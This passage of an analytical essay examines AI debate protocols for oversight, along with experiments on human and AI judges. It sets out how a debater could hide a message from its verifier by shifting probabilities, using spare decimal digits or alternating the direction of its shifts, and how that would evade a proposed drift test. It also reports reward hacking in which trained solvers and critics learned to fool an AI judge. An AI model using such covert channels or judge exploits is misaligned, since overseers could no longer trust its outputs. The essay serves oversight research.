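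The Lipschitz condition does not cover alterations that depend on the whole debate so far, as the earlier counterexamples showed, but the proof of Theorem 1 assumes that it does. This gap does not matter for a constant shift, provided that A does not alter routine steps. A's estimates are right on average, so when Q is +1 the debate is a run of M with a single altered oracle, whose probabilities are all higher by Δ. The original condition applies directly to that oracle and limits the effect on M's output to KΔ, which is less than 1/2400.

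The guarantee on verdicts therefore still holds. When B is honest, the shifting A wins on true claims about as often as an honest A would, and gains practically nothing on false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guaranteed that the right side would usually win, but their guarantee doesn't cover anything else a reader might learn from the debate.

Larger shifts are riskier. By Theorem 2, A's chance of winning is at most the chance that B lets the first figure pass, plus one percentage point. In a debate of a million rounds, each debater in this theorem takes the average of about 87 million simulated answers per round, so two honest estimates typically differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. B objects when A's figure differs from its own by at least 1/(2d), which is 0.33 percentage points for K = 1. The chance that B objects therefore jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as the shift passes 0.33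 points. A shift of 0.25 points is six times the limit in Theorem 1, yet an honest B would almost never object to it. A would lose only if B objected without seeing a large enough difference, in which case V would rule against A because V's tolerance is narrower than B's.

### From a tiny shift to a readable message

Theorem 3 says that the disclosure grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, where T is the number of rounds, until it reaches a ceiling set by the initial uncertainty about Q. (The paper's discussion gives the rate as Δ × T, but the theorem and its proof both have the square.)

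The square arises for the same reason as in the arithmetic of repetition. Suppose people are evenly split on every question. Each bit of the run then equals 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ if Q is +1, and 1/2 − Δ if Q is −1. Each bit is therefore a vote on Q with an advantage of Δ, and a reader who takes the majority needs a number of votes proportional to 1/Δ² to determine Q reliably.

For K = 1, d is 150, so the largest shift that Theorem 1 allows is 1/2400, or about 0.0004. With that shift, Δ² × T reaches 1 after 5.76 million rounds. By then the shifts have added an average of 2,400 ones to the 2.88 million expected by chance, while the count typically varies by about 1,200. The table below shows how well a reader could guess Q from the count if both values of Q were equally likely at the start.

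| Rounds | Chance of guessing Q correctly | Information about Q, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53% | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 80% | 0.37 |
| 5.76 million | 98% | 0.91 |

The formula in the paper's proof guarantees only about 0.19 bits after 5.76 million rounds, because it has to hold for any probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 and for debates that B stops.

A contract with a thousand clauses and one question per clause would reveal almost nothing this way. But with the published constants and K = 1, a debate that B stops takes less human effort than running M once on real people only if that run involves more than 19.9 million questions. In a debate of that length, a reader could guess Q correctly 99.99% of the time. The number of rounds needed to reveal Q and the number of human answers both grow with K², so the comparison is the same for any K.

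Reducing d lowers the number of human answers needed but makes the leak faster. With d = 20, V needs only about 59,000 answers, but A can shift its figures by 0.3 percentage points, and 102,400 rounds are enough for a guess that is right 98% of the time.

Theorem 3 requires every probability to lie between 0.01 and 0.99. Holland and colleagues say that nearly certain steps leave little room to shift the probability and can be left out of the count. So T is in effect the number of questions on which people disagree, which may be a small part of a long computation.

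The reader must also know the true probabilities. Someone who doesn't know how many ones to expect can't recognise an excess of 2,400, and V can't find out the expected number without asking people about every question. Another AI system that predicts human answers as well as A does could decode the message far more easily. The theorem measures how much information the debate contains, but nobody has shown that a human judge would notice that information or be influenced by it. The bridge example is misleading in this respect, because evidence that points to neglected maintenance influences an ordinary reader in a way that a shift of 0.04 percentage points does not.

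### Who sees the debate

Holland and colleagues assume that V sees every bit of the run if B never stops the debate. In the 2023 protocol, V only has to read the last bit. The shifts change the probability of that bit so little that V would learn almost nothing about Q by reading it alone. The paper suggests restricting access to the transcript, among other measures, but warns that each would need its own analysis.

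However, developers may want to keep full transcripts for audits or later training, and these can leak. Chiesa and colleagues cite a DeepSeek database with over a million log entries, including chat histories, that anyone could open without a password.

If B does stop the debate, V sees the exact figure that A stated, which can reveal Q. Suppose A averages 1,000 simulated answers, so that its estimate is a whole number of thousandths, and then adds 0.0004 if Q is +1 or subtracts 0.0004 if Q is −1. An estimate of 0.750 becomes 0.7504 or 0.7496. Whatever the estimate, the last digit is 4 if Q is +1 and 6 if Q is −1.

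Holland and colleagues assume that V sees only the disputed figure. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate so that all parties can read all messages, including the probabilities A states in every round. Any reader could then learn Q from the first probability, without waiting for millions of rounds. A could also send a longer message in the extra decimal places, which don't affect V's test.

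Making A round its figures to the nearest 0.0005 would be a partial remedy. It would remove the spare digits and reduce accuracy by at most 0.025 percentage points, but A could still choose between neighbouring values.

The signed answers that Chiesa and colleagues propose would hide the run from V altogether. This protects a secret only if A wants to keep it, because a dishonest A could still hide a message in the random choices it makes during the cryptographic proof.

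### A test for drift

One might try to remove the incentive by rewarding A for stating accurate probabilities. Holland and colleagues argue that this isn't enough in general, because A may value the disclosure more than the reward. They propose instead to give B a second kind of objection, for figures that are individually acceptable but lean in the same direction over the last W rounds:

1. B adds up the differences between A's figures and its own estimates over these rounds, counting differences in opposite directions as positive and negative. It objects if the total is at least √W/(2d) in either direction.
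2. V collects 192d² ln(100W) human answers for each of the W rounds and calculates the same total with its own estimates.
3. V rejects A's claim if its total is at least √W/(4d) in either direction.

This works because sampling errors partly cancel, while a constant shift accumulates. Over W rounds, the total error grows in proportion to √W, and the shift adds up to WΔ. The shift therefore stands out once Δ is about 1/(d√W). By Theorem 4, an A that shifts its figures by at least this much wins at most one debate in 150. An A that doesn't shift them still wins at least 60% of debates about true claims, however B uses its new right to object.

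The price is in human answers. These are the numbers for K = 1:

| Window W | Shift that almost always loses, in percentage points | Human answers if B objects to drift |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.17 | 510 million |
| 256 | 0.04 | 11.2 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 597 billion |

A window of 256 rounds is long enough to catch the largest shift that Theorem 1 allows, but V then needs more answers than there are people on Earth. V could detect equally small shifts by narrowing its tolerance for single figures to a sixteenth of its width, which would take 5.1 billion answers about one disputed question. A and B would then have to simulate 256 times as many answers in every round. The window test avoids this extra simulation but doesn't reduce the human effort.

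The paper doesn't mention that a window of 45 rounds would also catch A's strategies in both of the earlier counterexamples to the 2023 protocol, though A could use smaller shifts against a machine that asks more questions.

A fixed window also slows disclosure without preventing it. If A makes its shift 16 times smaller, it can still reveal Q in a debate 256 times as long. A window that covered the whole debate would stop a constant shift from disclosing more than a trace of Q. But V would then have to collect tens of millions of answers to every question M asks, whereas running M on real people takes one answer per question.

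A can also avoid the test by varying the direction of its shifts. Suppose A and some reader agree on a random-looking sequence of ups and downs, which A follows if Q is +1 and reverses if Q is −1. With shifts of 1/(16d), the total over a window is typically about √W/(16d), an eighth of what B needs to object. The reader, who knows the sequence, learns as much as before, while V, who doesn't, sees only noise. Theorem 4 covers only constant shifts, so it doesn't rule this out.

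When A proposes the solution itself, it can send a hidden message without using the margin for noise. If several research plans would convince V, A can send the message through its choice of plan, and no test of A's probabilities would reveal this.

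## How well do real judges fit the model?

In the stochastic model, people answer one small question at a time, and each question has a fixed frequency of "yes" answers. In experiments on debate, a judge usually reads a whole debate about a claim and decides which side is right, so the judge's accuracy is closer to a verdict advantage than to an answer advantage. The judge's opinion before the debate is closer to what an oracle supplies. Researchers also report averages over many claims, while completeness and soundness are defined by the worst case.

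Earlier experiments, such as *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), mostly gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. In these experiments, human judges were more accurate and better calibrated with debate than with a single adviser. More recent work examines debate with judges who already have opinions.

### Do judges beat guessing?

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans to judge 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge answered "true" or "false", talked with an AI system for three rounds, and answered again. In debate sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued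 for opposite answers. In the comparison sessions, which researchers call consultancy, one copy argued for an answer picked at random.

| Sessions | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 227 | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

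These judges beat guessing, with an average advantage of about 0.12 on their own and 0.2 after a debate. Sceptics gained as much from debate as the others. But they also gained from consultancy, and their 4.7-point edge with debate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

The comparison between the two formats is slightly biased towards debate. Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 debate judges from the original 68 for their thoughtful engagement during the consultancy sessions, which had also given them practice. A revised version from October 2025 added human judges on climate claims, where debate had a smaller lead.

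A larger experiment had less accurate judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two specific statements before and after reading one debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

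The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The test for the debate result compares the judges with their own earlier answers, so it doesn't show that they did better than chance. The percentages are consistent with 53 right answers out of 92 after debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

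The debate group also started about ten points below the other groups. If people's answers are partly random, as the stochastic model assumes, a group that was unlucky the first time would tend to score higher the second time even without a debate. Final accuracy differed by 8.9 points between debate and consultancy, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four with groups of this size.

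The same paper has better evidence. In another group, judges' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate and before they discussed it with each other. Across the two groups, about 61% of some 220 judges were right after reading a debate. Random guessing would do that well less than one time in a thousand.

### An advantage on average or on every question?

Neither experiment collected enough judgements per question to show whether people have an advantage on each one. Rahman and colleagues ran fewer than four debate sessions per claim, and Carro and colleagues had about one judge per statement in their main debate group. An average alone doesn't show whether a majority vote would help, as with the two groups of judges in the earlier example.

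If people split 60 to 40 on a claim, a researcher needs 133 answers to find out with 99% reliability whether most people are right about it. Testing 121 claims would take about 16,000 sessions. At eleven minutes each, the average in the experiment, these would take almost 3,000 hours, compared with about 80 hours for the 448 debates that Rahman and colleagues ran.

Carro and colleagues grouped judgements they had already collected and took a majority vote in each group. After the debate, the majority was right in 62.5% of groups, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups of about three people. Three independent judges who each have a 61% chance of being right on every question would have a correct majority 66% of the time. With so few groups, the results are consistent with that figure, but also with no benefit from voting.

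A judge's confidence is some guide to whether the answer is right. Judgements made after a debate with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. A verifier who accepted only these would discard just under three quarters of all judgements, and a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

### Judges who start from a wrong belief

The results of Rahman and colleagues can be used to calculate how often a debate changed a judge's mind in each direction. The judge started with the wrong answer in 165 of the 448 debate sessions and ended with the right one in 74 of those (45%). Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 15% of the time. Judges were therefore about three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but most who started with the wrong answer kept it.

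Whether that is enough depends on how many people start out wrong about the same claim. If the two rates applied to every claim, the share of people who are right after a debate would be 45% plus 0.4 times the share who were right before, so a majority would end up right as long as more than about 13% started out right. Asking more people would then work on almost every claim.

But the rates vary with confidence. Judges who began with a wrong answer and little confidence in it (up to 40 out of 100) corrected it 61.5% of the time. Judges with strong confidence (70 or more) corrected wrong answers only 33.3% of the time and abandoned right ones 13.1% of the time. At the strong-confidence rates, about 31% of people must start out right for the majority to end up right. If three quarters of the public confidently hold a misconception, the debate leaves 53% of people wrong, and a large vote confirms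 the misconception. Claims that mislead most people may also be harder to correct than others, which would make the outcome worse.

One-sided advice is far more likely to mislead a judge. When the judge had started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge switched to the wrong answer about half the time.

Carro and colleagues provide the clearest example of an average that combines two opposite results, though their judges were AI models. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief about a topic, then showed it the same debates in both cases. Average accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%, but it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with the false belief. Asking more judges with the false belief would make the wrong verdict practically certain. Among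 the commercial models, judges with false beliefs improved most with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 3.5% to 20.2%, but about four out of five of their verdicts were still wrong.

A model that has been told what to believe may simply be following instructions, so these figures say little about mistaken people. Without any such instructions, the models started with much higher accuracy and debate had mixed effects:

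| AI judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Gemma, a small open model, did no better than chance after reading arguments from both sides. Judges can therefore lose an advantage they have on their own when capable debaters present arguments to them.

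### Would the same question get the same answers again?

The stochastic oracle draws its answer at random each time it is asked a question, with fixed probabilities. To test whether people behave this way, a researcher would ask many people the same question and ask some of them again later.

The human experiments above were not designed to test the model. Their judges answered the same question twice but heard arguments in between, so a changed answer may come from persuasion or from the judge's own inconsistency. In the debates of Rahman and colleagues, judges gave the same answer both times in 74% of sessions. If all claims were equally difficult, two independent answers with the same average accuracies would match only 55% of the time. The higher observed rate could mean that judges remember and defend their first answer, or that some claims are easy and others hard. A control group that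 answered twice with no debate in between would help to separate the effect of the arguments from ordinary inconsistency.

The earlier study of annotation errors by Chew and colleagues offers indirect evidence, since it attributed much of the disagreement in its task to stable differences in interpretation. If that is typical, the frequency of "yes" reflects a mixture of people with fixed opinions, and a developer who recruits from a different country or website may get a different frequency. Rahman and colleagues recruited equal numbers of sceptics and mainstream believers, so even their overall percentages depend on the mix they chose.

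Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates that people had judged. Its verdicts matched the human ones 67.9% of the time, compared with about 58% for two judges of the same accuracy who err independently. Even a perfect predictor might do no better, because if 68% of people would call a claim true, someone who knows that figure can still guess one person's answer only 68% of the time. The stochastic protocol requires debaters to predict this frequency, and comparing a model with one person per debate can't show how well the model predicts it.

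AI judges fit this part of the model much better, because a developer can ask an AI judge the same question any number of times, clearing its memory each time, so that the answers are independent draws. The developer can also control how much the answers vary by setting the temperature. Carro and colleagues ran the commercial models at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose the most likely continuation at every step. This removes nearly all the randomness, so repeating a question would add almost no information.

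Judges who talk to each other no longer give independent answers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer during discussion 25% of the time, while judges in the majority did so 8% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, although panels of different models showed the reverse. For people, accuracy was about the same with discussion after the debate (62.2% compared with 63.0%). A verifier who wants the benefits of repetition should therefore collect answers separately, as the model assumes.

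### Does a critic help a weak judge?

In the protocols, B's job is to direct V to an error that V couldn't have found alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a simple version of this with AI systems in every role. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and argues for its position, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic is required to argue for an answer it judges incorrect.

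The judges' score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems on its own, and how much the critic added to the judge's score.

| Task | Strong model (solves) | Judge (solves) | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
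| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

The second and third rows show no significant effect. In the first row, a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7.3 points, which was still significant.

A large difference in ability between the two models isn't enough for the critic to help. The pair in the third row differs by more than the pair in the first, yet its critic added nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separate the successes from the failures: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In both failures, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling them apart, and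 once a critic had spoken, the judge checked the solution far less often and instead summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony.

The 2023 protocols enforce the second condition by design. V never relies on B's claims, because it carries out the disputed step itself or asks people. The first condition corresponds to the assumption that an honest B can run M and find the error. If B is no better than V at recognising errors, the theorems don't apply either.

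When the critic helped, it was mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The rate of false approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, while false rejections stayed about the same. In the protocols' terms, the critic improved soundness with little loss of completeness. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

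The two conditions are a plausible pattern, but they come from only five pairs of models and future experiments could overturn them. Elasky and colleagues also caution that their test doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides, so it can't simply explain the mixed results that Carro and colleagues got with AI judges. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers, and the companion post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated labels in the datasets considered were often wrong. Some datasets had to be abandoned and the labels in others corrected.

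### What training does to the judge

All the experiments so far use debaters as they are. Debate is meant for training, though, and a debater that has learned from thousands of verdicts may know exactly where the judge goes wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model learns from the ratings of an AI judge.)

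The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic trained from the same model argued against the solution before the judge decided. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them in either kind of training.

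The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share in favour. In practice, the judge is a stochastic oracle, and the reward estimates p(z) from eight draws. The estimate is typically off by up to 18 percentage points, whereas V's tolerance in the published theorem is about 0.17 points for K = 1. This matters less in training, because the noise averages out over many solutions.

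The judge's systematic errors did not average out. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge rated highly. The judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. The judge was the same model throughout, but training shifted the solutions towards those it was more likely to misjudge. Its accuracy before training therefore does not reliably predict its accuracy afterwards.

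With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak, while the baseline peaked at 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. On a task without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so wouldn't know when to stop training.

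Part of the stability may come from the training setup. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so after the same number of steps the solver had been optimized less to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the solver learned to fool it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured single debates without training. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to make the judge's verdict match the right answer. The critic learned slowly, and they suspect that the judge was too noisy and too hard to sway.

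The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs with no limit on critique length, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they may keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a blog post that even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge *must* reject a solution because of its catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Kenton and colleagues cite a parallel study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

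Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and keep only the solver. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. The 2023 theorems instead rely on an honest B to defeat false claims, although a true claim has to survive any B.

Shouting wouldn't work in the stochastic protocol, because B's only move is to stop the debate. The raters then see only the disputed question and the passages A has put together for them. A trained A could still learn which presentations mislead people.

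### What a direct test would involve

None of these experiments tests the stochastic protocol itself. No debater states a probability that the researchers then compare with repeated human answers, and no experiment estimates K for the task. Elasky and colleagues say that their protocol differs from the theoretical ones.

Researchers could run a first test without a full debate. They would take a few hundred questions from a task such as the caffeine meta-analysis, have an AI system state how many people would say yes to each, and then put every question to 1,000 people. This would measure the frequency of yes answers to each question to within about 3 percentage points. It would also show how many questions have a clear majority, which determines whether the method with 31 people would be enough. Repeating the survey a month later with new people and some of the original ones would show whether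 the frequencies are stable and how often individuals contradict themselves.

Checking the accuracy the proof requires is much harder. With the published constants and K = 1, an honest debater's estimate must be within 0.08 percentage points of the truth. Measuring a frequency that precisely takes about 1.4 million answers when people are evenly split. With the smaller d of 20, the margin is 0.6 points and about 25,000 answers are enough, which is feasible for a handful of questions. The frequencies would also have to stay constant to within the same margin. If 75% of raters see a flaw in January and 73% in March, an honest A that learned its figures in January loses the debate in March.

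The choice of questions matters as much as the number of answers. Given Irving's warning about ordinary questions, a convincing test would use the questions that trained debaters bring to people and the passages those debaters choose to show.
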